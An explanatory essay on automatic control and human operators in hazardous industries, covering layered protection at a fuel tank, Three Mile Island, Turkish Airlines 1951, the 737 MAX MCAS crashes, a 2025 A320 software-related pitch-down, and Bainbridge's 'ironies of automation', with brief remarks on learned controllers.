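# Automated control, operator error and severe accidents: what nuclear power and other hazardous industries show about learned control

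## The parts of a controlled hazardous system

Many hazardous processes run under automatic controllers, which keep quantities such as a reactor's power, an airliner's altitude, a chemical vessel's pressure or a grid's frequency close to their intended values. People supervise and step in when something goes wrong. Engineers add further equipment, much of it idle for years at a time, to stop a fault from growing into an accident. Severe accidents often combine a failed part, an automatic response to the failure, and a human action that would have made sense if the instruments had been right.

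Most of what engineers know about such accidents comes from controllers that engineers wrote as rules or equations. That is beginning to change, even in cautious industries. According to *AI and Operational Boundaries* (Bye, 2026), nobody mentioned AI and nuclear power together three years ago, and now even regulators discuss its use.

### A fuel tank and its control loop

A fuel tank has all the relevant parts in a simple form. If a pipeline delivers 0.15 cubic metres of fuel a second to an upright tank with a cross-section of 100 square metres, the level rises at 0.15 ÷ 100 = 0.0015 metres a second, or 9 centimetres a minute. The tank eventually overflows unless something closes the inlet valve.

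A gauge measures the fuel level in the tank. An automatic filling controller reads the gauge and closes the inlet valve at the normal fill level. The same gauge sets off an alarm at a somewhat higher level, and an operator who hears it can close a valve from the control room or walk out to the tank and close one by hand. A separate high-level trip, with its own sensor, wiring and shut-off valve, is set higher still and stops the flow automatically. The overfill level, at which fuel escapes or the tank is damaged, is above the trip. A wall around the tank holds liquid that escapes.

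This layout follows British official guidance, *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites*, which says that each gap between levels must be deep enough for the response to be completed before the liquid reaches the next level. The response includes noticing the problem, working out what to do and doing it, and the designer has to assume the worst combination of filling rate and travel time. If the liquid rises 9 centimetres a minute, a ten-minute response needs a gap of at least 90 centimetres. The guidance also warns strongly against using the alarm to control routine filling. If the crew habitually fill the tank until the alarm sounds, they are using the alarm as the control and have one fewer warning when that control fails.

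The gauge, the filling controller and the inlet valve form a control loop. In such a loop, a sensor measures the process, a controller computes a response and an actuator carries it out. The sensor then measures how the response has changed the process. The operator is also part of the loop, which Bye defines as the functions that directly influence the plant's state in real time. This definition includes control-room staff but excludes maintenance engineers, whose work affects the plant later. Both the controller and an operator at a screen have access only to the gauge reading, not to the level itself.

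A learned controller is one whose behaviour comes from training on data or in simulation rather than from rules or equations someone wrote. Bye describes a machine-learning agent in the chemical industry that controlled the level of a tank for which a classic controller was inadequate, and that worked perfectly once trained. At the fuel tank, such an agent would replace the filling controller, with the same gauge as its input and the same valve as its output.

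### Protection and the safe state

If the gauge sticks at a reading below the normal fill level, the controller never closes the valve, and the alarm, which depends on the same gauge, never sounds. This is a common-cause failure, in which one fault disables several parts that looked like separate protections. The trip has its own sensor to guard against this. It belongs to the protection system, the equipment that is separate from the normal controller and brings the process to a safe state when a limit is reached.

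The preferred design in the British guidance is an automatic trip that is physically and electrically separate from the gauging system. The guidance also allows a second alarm that a person must act on, but the site then has to show that the person can do so reliably. According to *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites*, a protection system that includes an operator is unlikely to rate above the lowest of the industry's standard reliability grades.

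A safe state is a condition in which the process can stay without causing harm. For the tank, this means that the inlet is shut, the fuel is below the overfill level, and nothing is moving. Safe states are harder to reach or maintain in other processes. A reactor keeps producing heat from radioactive decay after the chain reaction stops, so its safe state requires continued cooling as well as shutdown. An airliner in flight has to land to reach a safe state. Even the tank has to be brought to its safe state carefully. A valve that slams shut can send a damaging pressure surge back up the pipeline, so some valves have to close slowly, and the level keeps rising while they do.

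Designers prefer equipment that fails towards the safe state. If a spring pushes the trip's valve shut and electric power holds it open, a power cut closes it. *Safety related terms for advanced nuclear plants* (1991), published by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), defines a component as fail-safe only with respect to a stated failure, and only if that failure leads directly to a safe condition. The spring-loaded valve is fail-safe against loss of power, but not against a piece of grit that stops it from closing.

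### Defence in depth

The tank has several protections in a row because any one of them can fail, an arrangement engineers call defence in depth. The usual scheme has five levels. The table lists them from the IAEA's *Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (1996), each with a rough counterpart at the tank.

| Level | Aim | Main means in a nuclear plant | At the fuel tank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prevent abnormal operation and failures | Conservative design, high quality in construction and operation | A sound tank, wide margins, a delivery plan that fits the free space |
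| 2 | Control abnormal operation and detect failures | Control, limiting and protection systems, surveillance | Filling controller, high-level alarm, operator |
| 3 | Control the accidents that the designers planned for | Engineered safety features, accident procedures | Separate high-level trip |
| 4 | Control severe conditions and limit their consequences | Complementary measures, accident management | Containing wall, emergency isolation of the pipeline |
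| 5 | Limit the harm from a large release | Off-site emergency response | Fire service, evacuation |

The IAEA kept all five levels when it revisited the scheme for small modular reactors, which are compact designs that often rely on natural forces for cooling. Its *Application of the Principle of Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (2024) allows the measures at each level to differ between designs, and puts more weight than its predecessor on keeping the levels independent.

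Independence is hard to achieve because a fire or flood can start an accident and also wreck the equipment meant to deal with it. Adding a second copy of a component, which engineers call redundancy, protects against a random breakdown of the first copy but not against a flaw that both copies share. Two float switches from one factory may both jam in the same cold spell. To guard against shared flaws, engineers use diversity, which means two or more components that do the same job but differ in working principle, manufacturer or design team. For example, a float switch can be paired with a radar sensor. The IAEA's safety glossary defines diversity as a way to reduce the possibility of common-cause failure.

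According to the IAEA, having several layers does not justify continuing to operate when one of them is out of order, though it can be tempting to do so while the rest still work.

### Passive and inherent safety

Unlike every other protection at the tank, the containing wall needs no signal, power or moving parts. This kind of protection is called passive safety. It relies on natural forces, the properties of materials or stored energy, and needs little or nothing from outside. The IAEA's 1991 paper treats passivity as a matter of degree. The scale runs from a wall, which is the most passive, to a system in which a battery opens a valve and the coolant then circulates by natural convection.

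Passive equipment can still fail. The wall may crack, or someone may leave its drain open, and even when it works it stops liquid but not vapour. However, a passive device does remove failures caused by a missing signal, a power cut or a person who does not act. It may also lengthen the grace period, the time a plant stays safe after a fault with no human action.

Inherent safety is a stronger claim, because it concerns the hazard itself rather than the protection against it. A tank of water cannot catch fire, whatever happens to its valves. The IAEA uses the term only for a hazard that the design has eliminated. It advises against calling a whole power reactor "inherently safe", because every practical design still has decay heat and radioactive material. Process engineers also use the term for reducing a hazard, so they would call a fuel depot inherently safer if it halved the amount of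 fuel it stored.

### Latent faults and two kinds of human error

The filling controller works at every delivery, so the crew soon find out if it breaks. The trip does nothing in a normal year. If its float jams in March, the tank looks and behaves as before until the level climbs high enough to need the trip, perhaps in November. A fault like this, which is present but has no visible effect until the faulty part is needed, is called a latent fault. The main remedy is regular proof testing. *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites* requires these tests to cover every element of the overfill protection, so it is not enough to test only the wiring, which would miss the jammed float.

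People introduce some of these faults. Bye notes that maintenance has long been linked to latent failures, which risk analysts call type A failures. He reports that many analysts wonder whether these failures will dominate in future plants. One reason he gives is the use of AI in design. If an assumption in a model is wrong, the plant may have a weakness that nobody knows about.

Analysts divide human errors into errors of omission and errors of commission. An operator who hears the alarm but does not close the valve makes an error of omission. One who closes the neighbouring tank's valve by mistake, or switches off the trip because it seems to be giving false readings, makes an error of commission. Omissions are easier to study because an analyst can go through the written procedure and ask what would happen if each step were skipped. There is no comparable list of the wrong actions a person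 might take. An omission can also create a latent fault. If a technician forgets to switch the trip back on after a test, the fault may stay hidden until the next test.

### Rare accidents and how to read a frequency

Risk analysts ask what can go wrong, how likely it is and what the consequences would be. Likelihood and consequences are separate. If the tank held water, an overflow would be a nuisance however often it happened. With petrol, an overflow can kill people and burn down the depot. An accident is high-consequence when the harm is too large or too lasting for anyone to accept it as routine and correct the design afterwards. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (Ee, O'Brien and colleagues, 2023) examined fields that use layered defences, from aviation to nuclear weapons design, and found that severe consequences of failure went together with complex technology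 and uncertainty about what might go wrong.

In nuclear power the usual measure of likelihood is core damage frequency, the calculated number of accidents per reactor-year that severely damage the fuel. A frequency of one in 10,000 per year means that the chance of such an accident is about 0.01 per cent each year, the same in the first year as in the fortieth if nothing about the plant changes. Over forty years the chance is about 0.4 per cent, or one in 250. A risk that sounds remote to the owner of one plant can still be quite alarming for an industry. For 400 such plants together, the expected rate is one accident every 25 years, and the chance of at least one in any given 25 years is about 63 per cent.

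Checking such a figure by counting accidents would take decades or centuries. If accidents occur independently at a constant rate of λ per plant per year, the chance of seeing none in *n* plant-years is e^(−λn). To conclude with 95 per cent confidence that the frequency is below λ, that chance must be no more than 5 per cent, so *n* must be at least about 3/λ. For a frequency of one in 10,000 per year, this means 30,000 plant-years without an accident, or 75 years for a fleet of 400 plants. In 1996 the IAEA expected future plants to stay below one in 100,000, which would take a fleet of the same size 750 years to confirm. By then the owners would have rebuilt the plants several times, and the record would describe plants that no longer exist.

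Engineers avoid this problem by counting failures of parts and combining them in a calculation called a probabilistic risk assessment. If two protections each fail once in a hundred demands, about 300 demands without a failure are enough to support the figure for each. A single protection that had to fail only once in 10,000 demands would need about 30,000. The IAEA observes that several independent levels therefore make a plant easier to assess as well as safer. Each component needs only moderate reliability, so its failures happen often enough to count.

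The calculation must assume that the protections are independent, which is false if a stuck gauge or a flood can affect several of them at once. It also accounts poorly for some important factors, among which the IAEA lists the quality of the organisation, the reliability of software and some types of human error. The agency's later report adds that values much below one in 100,000 would be difficult to validate. A calculated frequency is best read as a summary of what the analysts knew and assumed. It is useful for comparing designs and finding weak points, but much less trustworthy as a forecast.

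### What "operator error" names

Suppose the filling controller fails, the alarm sounds, and the tank overflows before the operator closes the valve. The designers set the alarm 45 centimetres below the overfill level, and the liquid rises 9 centimetres a minute, so the operator has five minutes to act. If the nearest working valve is eight minutes away on foot, no operator could prevent the overflow. The alarm's position and a latent fault in the untested trip explain the overflow. An investigator could still truthfully write "operator error", because the operator did not close the valve in time.

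The term "operator error" can describe very different events. If a gauge sticks and no alarm sounds, the operator "failed" to respond to a signal that never came. If an alarm rang for half an hour and a remote valve was within reach, the operator's conduct explains much more, though it would still matter how many other alarms were ringing and how long the shift had been. In both cases, the term identifies a point where a person's action or inaction let the accident continue, but not why the person acted that way or whether someone else in the same position would have done better. The remedy depends on the answers to those questions, and might be a higher margin, a new gauge, a shorter shift or different training.

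*Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites* gives useful checks on whether an operator could detect a problem, given the displays and the number of alarms; diagnose it, given the training, the procedures and any second fault happening at the same time; and act on it, given the distance to the valve and the protective clothing to put on first. The guidance also allows for hesitation by operators who expect criticism for shutting down an operation. Nuclear engineers began to study such questions seriously after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, which, according to the IAEA, illustrated the importance of human factors and of the interface between people and machines.

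The label also calls for caution because people prevent accidents as well as cause them, and accident files contain only the cases in which nobody noticed the problem. An operator who notices that a gauge has not moved for ten minutes and stops the delivery prevents an accident. The same IAEA report that treats human error as a threat to every layer of defence also relies on people to handle situations that no designer planned for, provided they have enough time and information.

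## How false signals turn faults into accidents

On the morning of 28 March 1979, the operators of Three Mile Island Unit 2, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, could have stopped the most serious accident in the history of American commercial nuclear power by closing one valve. They had well over an hour to do it, but their instruments led them to think that the reactor held too much water when it was losing water fast.

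### Three Mile Island, step by step

In a reactor of this type, pumps drive water past the hot fuel and on through the steam generators, where it heats a separate supply of water called feedwater. The feedwater boils, and its steam drives the turbine. The water around the fuel is hot enough to boil too, but normally stays liquid because its pressure is nearly 150 times that of the atmosphere. The pressurizer, a tall tank connected to the reactor's pipework, maintains this pressure. It holds water with a cushion of steam above. A relief valve at the top opens if the pressure climbs too high. If the relief valve sticks open, operators can close a second valve on the same pipe, the block valve.

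The feedwater pumps began to stop at 36 seconds past four in the morning, probably because water had leaked into the compressed-air system that worked some of the valves. Water had leaked into that system at least twice before.

| Time from the first pump stopping | In the plant | In the control room |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 8 seconds | The turbine shuts down, pressure rises, the relief valve opens and the reactor shuts down | Alarms sound for the two shutdowns |
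| 13 seconds | The relief valve should close but sticks open | A panel light gives the impression that the valve has closed |
| 14 seconds | Emergency feedwater pumps are running against closed valves | An operator sees that the pumps are running but misses two lights for the valves, one of them under a maintenance tag |
| 48 seconds | The water level in the pressurizer starts to rise while pressure falls | |
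| 2 minutes | Emergency injection starts automatically at about 1,000 gallons a minute | |
| About 4½ minutes | Injection drops to under 100 gallons a minute | An operator stops one injection pump and throttles the other |
| 5½ minutes | Water in the reactor starts to boil | The operators drain water from the system to bring the level down |
| 8 minutes | Feedwater reaches the steam generators | An operator finds the closed valves and opens them |
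| 1 hour 13 minutes to 1 hour 40 minutes | The main coolant pumps shake because they are pumping steam along with water | The operators switch off two pumps, then the other two |
| 2 hours 22 minutes | The leak stops | The operators close the block valve |
| About 3 hours 20 minutes | Full injection resumes for 18 minutes | The operators restart the injection pumps |

Every automatic system that mattered in the first two minutes worked, except the relief valve. The valve's indicator light depended on the electric power that opened the valve, regardless of the valve's actual position. When that power went off, the light indicated that the valve was closed. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found that the operators relied on this light and so did not heed other signs of a leak.

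In the first 100 minutes, about 32,000 gallons (120 cubic metres), over a third of the system's water, escaped through the relief valve and the pipe the operators were using to drain the system. The loss averaged 320 gallons a minute. Injection at the automatic rate of 1,000 gallons a minute would have replaced it three times over, but injection at less than 100 gallons a minute could replace less than a third of it.

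The accident would have remained a minor inconvenience to the plant's owner if the relief valve had closed, if the crew had recognised the leak and closed the block valve early, or if they had left injection alone. The President's Commission concluded that injection at full flow would have prevented core damage even with the relief valve stuck open. Instead, the metal cladding failed on about 90 per cent of the fuel rods. The outer barriers held much better. People living near the plant received an average radiation dose of about 1 millirem, compared with about 6 from a chest X-ray, according to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*.

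### Why the level rose while the reactor lost water

The operators used the water level in the pressurizer to judge how much water the reactor held. This works well in normal operation because the rest of the system is full, so adding water raises the level in the pressurizer and losing water lowers it. The method fails if steam forms outside the pressurizer.

The stuck valve caused that. It let steam out of the top of the pressurizer, so the cushion shrank and water from the pipework rose to replace it. It also lowered the pressure throughout the system, which lowered the water's boiling point, and after five and a half minutes the hot water in the reactor began turning to steam. Under those conditions steam takes up about fifteen times as much room as the water it came from.

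Suppose one cubic metre of water in the reactor boils and becomes 15 cubic metres of steam. The pipework cannot stretch, so the steam pushes 14 cubic metres of water up into the pressurizer. If 10 cubic metres leave through the relief valve over the same period, the pressurizer still gains 4 and its level rises. Yet the system as a whole has lost 10 cubic metres, and steam has replaced some of the water near the fuel. Similarly, when someone opens a shaken bottle of lemonade, the liquid rises up the neck even as the bottle loses its contents.

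Along with boiling, injection contributed to the rise by adding water for a few minutes. The steam generators, which had no feedwater, also boiled dry after 1 minute 45 seconds, and the reactor's water then heated up and expanded.

The gauge correctly showed throughout that the pressurizer was filling up. But the operators needed to know how much water covered the fuel, and no instrument measured that. The NRC explains that the reactor vessel was always full in normal operation, so a level gauge inside it seemed unnecessary.

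### Why the wrong action looked right

Edward Frederick, the operator who cut the injection, later testified that the fast-rising level had convinced him that too much water was being injected. He expected the system to "go solid", meaning that water would fill the pressurizer completely and leave no steam cushion. Water hardly compresses, so in a solid system even slight heating can raise the pressure sharply, which might damage the pipework. The operators' training had taught them to prevent this, and they followed it correctly, but it was wrong for a reactor that was leaking from the top of its pressurizer.

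Their training had also done little to help them recognise such a leak. The regulator had focused mostly on large pipe breaks, in which pressure and level fall together. George Kunder, the plant's superintendent of technical support, arrived 45 minutes into the accident and later testified that he had never seen a high level and low pressure at the same time. The control-room crew had not met the combination in simulator sessions either. According to the President's Commission, even the written procedure for a stuck relief valve did not mention that the reactor would keep losing coolant until someone closed the block valve.

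The pipe leading away from the relief valve was also much too hot for the valve to have closed. One emergency procedure treated 200°F (93°C) as a sign of an open valve, and recorders later showed that the temperature had reached 285°F (141°C). But a valve had been leaking slightly for some time and had not been repaired. The crew were used to readings close to 200°F, which made a high reading almost useless as a warning. William Zewe, the shift supervisor, remembered about 230°F and put it down to heat left over from the valve's brief opening.

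At 11 minutes an alarm showed water collecting at the bottom of the containment building. By then more than 100 alarms had gone off. Some key indicators were on the back of the control panel, and the alarm printer fell more than an hour behind events. These details explain why the crew missed the evidence of a leak, but a well-trained operator should have recognized one from the combination of falling pressure and steady coolant temperature after injection started.

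The same problem had already occurred in September 1977 at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, which had a reactor from the same manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox. A relief valve stuck open, the level rose as pressure fell, and the operators interfered with injection. The incident did no serious harm because the plant was running at only 9 per cent power and someone closed the block valve after about 20 minutes. The President's Commission found that a Babcock & Wilcox engineer had warned in an internal memorandum that the same event at full power might well uncover the core. An NRC official and an engineer at another utility had raised related concerns. Neither the manufacturer nor the regulator passed clear instructions to the plants.

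The government's WASH-1400 study of 1974, an early probabilistic risk assessment, had also found that small leaks like this one were much more likely than large breaks. By 1979, American plants had accumulated more than 400 reactor-years of operation. The commission concluded from the study's figures that an accident like Three Mile Island was to be expected within that time. The NRC had the calculation but did not use it systematically.

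### Turkish Airlines 1951

People overrode a correct automatic response at Three Mile Island, but the crew of Turkish Airlines flight 1951 did not override a wrong one in time as they approached Amsterdam's Schiphol airport on 25 February 2009.

The first fault was in the Boeing 737-800's left radio altimeter, which measures height by bouncing radio waves off the ground. The Dutch Safety Board (2010), which investigated the accident, reported that the altimeter gave a height of −8 feet. AVweb's *Faulty Altimeter Downed Boeing 737, Investigators Say* reports that the plane was actually at 1,950 feet.

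The autothrottle, which controls engine power, got its height readings from this altimeter. It normally closes the throttles just before touchdown, when the height is below 27 feet and the flaps are set for landing. A reading of −8 feet met the height condition. Nothing marked the reading as invalid, and the autothrottle did not compare it with the reading from the right altimeter, which was working properly.

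The autopilot used the right-hand altimeter and kept following the approach path, while the other automatic system was finishing a landing. As the aircraft slowed, the autopilot raised the nose to stay on the path, which slowed the aircraft further.

*Automation at Odds* (Lacagnina, 2010) describes three pilots in the cockpit: a captain who was also acting as instructor, a first officer gaining experience of the route, and a safety pilot who was there to observe. According to the Flight Safety Foundation's summary of the official findings, air traffic control had brought them in high and close to the runway. They therefore had to lose height and speed together, so the closed throttles looked normal at first because the early effect of the fault resembled what the pilots wanted the aircraft to do.

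The crew had roughly 100 seconds between the throttles closing and the stall warning. They applied power only when the control column began to shake, just below 500 feet, according to a summary of the Dutch Safety Board's investigation report, *Crashed during approach, Boeing 737-800, near Amsterdam Schiphol Airport, 25 Feb 2009*. The first officer pushed the throttles forward, but the autothrottle was still on and pulled them back. The pilots took nine seconds to open them fully. By then the aircraft was too low to recover. Nine of the 135 people on board died.

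### The 737 MAX crashes

Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed near Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people. Both aircraft were Boeing 737 MAX 8s. On each, a single faulty sensor repeatedly triggered an automatic function that few airline pilots had heard of before the first crash.

The sensor was a vane on the side of the nose that measured the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. A wing stalls if this angle becomes too large. Boeing added the function, called MCAS (Manoeuvring Characteristics Augmentation System), because the MAX's larger engines changed how the aircraft handled at high angles of attack. With the autopilot off and the flaps retracted, MCAS pushed the nose down if the measured angle was too high. The aircraft had two vanes, but MCAS used only one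 on any given flight.

MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, the large movable surface at the tail, which can overpower the smaller elevators that pilots move with the control column. Each activation could turn the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees over about nine seconds. A pilot could interrupt this with a switch on the control column, but MCAS could start again five seconds after the pilot released it. On earlier 737s, pulling the column back also stopped automatic nose-down movement of the stabiliser. Boeing removed that protection for MCAS because a pilot near a stall might well be pulling back.

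On the Lion Air aircraft, the left vane read about 21 degrees too high. Technicians had fitted it the day before, and Indonesian investigators concluded that a repair shop had probably misaligned it. The captain countered MCAS more than twenty times, then gave control to the first officer, who corrected less strongly. The aircraft hit the sea within twelve minutes of take-off.

The Ethiopian crew had a bulletin that Boeing issued after the first crash. Soon after take-off, the reading from their left vane jumped to about 75 degrees, while the right one read about 15. They switched off the stabiliser's electric motor, as the bulletin advised, and then had to move the stabiliser with a hand wheel. But the engines were still near take-off power, and the plane was flying so fast that the force of the air on the tail made the wheel too hard to turn. The flight data indicate that electric power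 to the stabiliser came back near the end of the six-minute flight, after which MCAS pushed the nose down again.

Boeing's safety assessment assumed that pilots would recognise and counter an unwanted stabiliser movement within about four seconds, much less time than either crew took. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) criticised this assumption in 2019 because Boeing had tested the movement without the other alarms that a bad vane would cause. On both accident flights, the false angle reading also set off a stall warning and corrupted the speed and altitude displays. According to a 2020 report by the House of Representatives' transportation committee, a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator in 2012 and judged the result catastrophic.

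### Voting among sensors

In all three crashes the aircraft carried a second sensor with a good reading. A computer can detect that readings of 1,950 feet and −8 feet disagree, but it cannot determine from those numbers alone which is wrong. It can only stop using both and warn the crew. Boeing's revised MCAS, for example, compares the two vanes and stays off if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees. Switching off is reasonable for a function that an aircraft can do without for one flight, but not for one that must keep working.

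With a third sensor, the computer can choose between readings that disagree. Suppose the 737 at Schiphol had carried three radio altimeters, reading 1,950, 1,946 and −8 feet. In two-out-of-three voting, an action goes ahead only if at least two readings meet the condition for it. The autothrottle closes the throttles below 27 feet, and only one reading is that low, so the throttles would stay as they are. Controllers that need a number instead of a yes or no can use middle-value selection, which sorts the readings and takes the middle one, here 1,946 feet. An average would be much worse, because the bad reading would pull it down to 1,296 feet.

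The gain in reliability is large if the sensors fail independently. If each of the three has a 1 per cent chance of giving a badly wrong reading, the chance that at least two do so together is 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³, or about one in 3,400. Middle-value selection fails slightly less often than this, because two faults in opposite directions can leave the correct reading in the middle, as with readings of −8, 1,950 and 6,000 feet.

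Both methods fail when two sensors are wrong in the same direction. If a second altimeter also fails and reads −6 feet, the vote is two to one for closing the throttles, and the middle value is −6. A single cause can produce both faults, as when water froze inside two of the three angle-of-attack sensors on an A320 near Perpignan in 2008. The formula above does not apply to such common-cause failures.

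Voting also does not help when a reading is accurate but measures the wrong thing. Three level gauges on the pressurizer at Three Mile Island would all have shown it filling up, and the operators would have had even more reason to cut the injection. Voting cannot correct an error that arises afterward in the computer that uses the result, either.

### The A320 pitch-down of October 2025

A computer error is the main suspected cause of a recent event with no known sensor fault. On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue Airbus A320 was cruising at 35,000 feet over the Gulf of Mexico in smooth air when its nose dropped without any command from the pilots, and it lost about 100 feet. Of the 124 people on board, 22 suffered minor injuries, according to the NTSB's preliminary report, reproduced in Adam Report's *Airbus A320-232, N605JB, incident occurred on October 30, 2025* (2026). The autopilot corrected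 the drop after four to five seconds, according to a notice from the French accident investigation bureau, the BEA's *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025*. No crew could have been expected to diagnose the fault in that time. The pilots' main decision was to divert to Tampa afterwards.

The A320 has two elevator aileron computers (ELACs), which help move the surfaces that raise or lower the nose and roll the aircraft. AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025* quotes a JetBlue service report that identified the second ELAC as the source of the pitch-down. The airline replaced that computer, but the suspected weakness was in a software version, L104, that thousands of other aircraft might also carry.

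On 28 November, Airbus (2025) announced that intense solar radiation could corrupt data that the flight controls depend on. Its alert to airlines the same day, *Removal of ELAC B L104* (2025), described a vulnerability to solar flares in one type of ELAC when running L104 software. The same type running earlier software did not have the problem, nor did another type of ELAC.

Daniels (2026), in *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?*, explains how a software update could make a computer sensitive to radiation. A high-energy particle can flip a bit in a computer's memory or processor, turning a 0 into a 1 or the reverse. Airliners usually guard against this by having several channels do the same calculation and vote on the output, so that the other channels outvote one with a flipped bit. Software can add further protection. On the A380's landing-gear system, which Daniels helped to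 write, the software kept three copies of each critical value so that it could detect and repair a corrupted one. He suspects that the update, L104, added a function that the other channels did not check and that lacked enough protection of this kind. He says this is a guess, since Airbus has not published the details.

Investigators and regulators are more cautious than Airbus about the cause. The NTSB's preliminary text refers to a concern with the ELAC software design as a possible contributing factor. The BEA's short notice places the pitch-down during a likely switchover from one ELAC to the other and does not mention radiation. The latest order from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026), was issued in July and still describes a malfunction of the affected computer as only a possible contributing factor. These accounts may be compatible,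 because a corrupted value could have upset one computer and led to a switchover to the other. But no published evidence shows that radiation struck this aircraft's computer at that moment.

The remedy did not depend on settling this question. Twenty-nine days after the event, Airbus told airlines to return to the previous software, L103+, before the next flight, and regulators made the instruction compulsory. They acted because, in the worst case, the elevators could move sharply enough to overstress the aircraft. Mechanics had to change both ELACs because both ran the same software, and the work took about three hours per aircraft.

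About 6,000 aircraft worldwide were potentially affected, and by 1 December Airbus (2025) reported that fewer than 100 still needed the change. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026) covered 2,007 American aircraft, of which about 550 might need work. EASA's July directive still bans L104 in the affected aircraft but also accepts later ELAC versions that Airbus has approved.

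The speed of this correction is perhaps the most encouraging part of this case. By contrast, a specific warning about a known fault had not reached other plants eighteen months after Davis-Besse. After Lion Air 610, the 737 MAX kept flying with the same MCAS until the second crash, more than four months later.

### Who was at fault

Investigators have rarely agreed on how to divide the blame in these cases. At Three Mile Island they differ mostly in emphasis. The President's Commission found that the operators took some improper actions and turned what should have been a minor incident into a severe accident, but also that their training was deficient, their procedures inadequate and their control room badly designed for an emergency. The NRC likewise lists personnel error, design deficiencies and component failures. The sociologist Charles Perrow went further and attributed the accident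 more to the plant's complexity than to any person's mistake.

The Davis-Besse incident is strong evidence that the operators' error at Three Mile Island came mostly from problems with training and design. A different crew at a different plant misread the same instruments in the same way. Better operators at Three Mile Island probably would not have solved the problem, since neither crew had received the instructions that engineers had already recommended.

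The evidence on Turkish Airlines 1951 is more mixed. The Dutch Safety Board attributed the crash to a combination of circumstances, including the altimeter, the air traffic control instructions and the crew's failure to abandon an approach that had gone wrong. James Albright, a pilot who writes about accidents, thinks the Dutch investigators were too kind to the crew. In his case study, he complains that they blamed Boeing's design and treated the pilots "as if they were bystanders to the crash". According to the encyclopedia article *Turkish Airlines Flight 1951*, the *New York Times* made almost the opposite complaint in a 2020 investigation, saying that the Dutch report had left out or played down criticism of Boeing under pressure from the company and American officials.

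A crew could have recovered from this fault. The same aircraft's altimeter had caused the same throttle fault on two earlier flights, and both landed safely. Dutch News' *Faulty altimeter, crew failings caused Turkish airline crash* (2010) reports that, in simulator tests, the aircraft would not have crashed if the pilots had acted as soon as it began to lose speed. But it also reports that nobody had told the crew about the altimeter problems and that their training had not prepared them for this. The cockpit recording indicates that the captain knew the altimeter was faulty but not what else it would affect. Boeing knew that a bad altimeter could close the throttles in flight but, according to Albright, reasoned that the cockpit had enough warnings to alert the crew. The crew should have been watching their speed, and Boeing was relying on that to catch a fault it already knew about.

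The argument about the 737 MAX has been sharper. Indonesian investigators listed nine contributing factors for Lion Air 610, covering the design and certification of MCAS, the misaligned vane, the airline's maintenance records and the crew's handling of the aircraft. The day before the crash, another crew met the same fault on the same aircraft, switched off the stabiliser motor and flew on to Jakarta. Defenders of the design can fairly cite this as evidence that pilots could cope, but that crew had help from an extra pilot who happened to be riding in the cockpit. Their logbook entry also left out important details, so the next crew did not have them.

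Ethiopian investigators attributed the second crash to MCAS. The NTSB agreed that MCAS contributed, but argued that the crew would have saved the aircraft by correctly following the procedures of the time. The BEA also thought that the Ethiopian report paid too little attention to the crew. The Ethiopians suspected that the vane had an electrical fault, whereas the NTSB thought that something had struck it, most likely a bird.

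The NTSB is probably right that the pilots could have avoided the second crash, at least in the first minute or two. But that is little evidence that the design was acceptable. Boeing's assessment had relied on pilots to correct the fault within seconds, and two of the three crews failed to save their aircraft. Boeing also admitted in a 2021 settlement with US prosecutors that two of its technical pilots had misled the regulator about MCAS. Their deception kept information about the system out of pilots' manuals, so the crews cannot be blamed for lacking it.

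In the A320 case, nobody has seriously blamed the pilots. AirlineGeeks' *Passengers Sue JetBlue, Airbus Over Sudden Midair Descent* reports that the passengers allege JetBlue already knew of a recurring autopilot fault during ELAC switchovers, and that they cite the BEA's notice against the radiation explanation. If JetBlue did know, it had a warning comparable to the one from Davis-Besse. The passengers' claims are untested, however, and the NTSB has not yet published a finding on the cause.

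## Handing control back to a person

A handover happens when automation stops or reaches its limits and a person must take control. The crews at Schiphol and on the 737 MAX had to take over from automation that was still running and doing the wrong thing. Handovers often go badly even when the automation switches itself off, which should make them easier because the operator at least knows that something has changed. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why in *Ironies of Automation* (1983).

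### Bainbridge's argument

A designer who thinks operators are unreliable tries to remove them from the system, but automates only the tasks that are easy to specify. Operators are left with an arbitrary collection of other jobs, mostly watching the automation and taking over when it fails. They also have to deal with the designer's mistakes.

Taking over requires skill, and skill fades without use. Bainbridge cites studies in which process operators had to move a plant from one steady level to another. Experienced operators did this quickly with few adjustments, while novices made the plant swing above and below the target. An expert who has spent years watching a screen may control the plant like a novice again. Such an operator also has trouble telling whether the swings come from the fault or from their own clumsy corrections. When a person needs to take over, the plant is usually behaving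 abnormally, so controlling it takes more skill than usual.

Knowledge fades in a similar way. If a plant needs a manual takeover once every ten years and five crews share the shifts, each crew can expect one every fifty years, which is longer than a career. Classroom teaching is a poor substitute because people forget what they never apply. Bainbridge noted a concern that the automated plants of her time relied on operators who had learned by running plants by hand, and that later generations would not have this experience.

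Operators also need to know what the plant is currently doing. In manually controlled plants, some operators arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for how the plant was running. An operator who has to take over suddenly has no such preparation and must act on whatever the displays show in the first few seconds.

Operators cannot stay prepared just by watching closely, because even highly motivated people cannot watch a display on which almost nothing happens for more than about half an hour without missing things. An automatic alarm is therefore needed, and someone has to notice if it fails. Keeping a written log does not solve this, since operators can copy down numbers without taking them in. Operators also face what Bainbridge called "an impossible task" when a computer uses more information, and uses it faster, than a person can follow. They can judge whether its decisions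 look acceptable but cannot check them as they happen.

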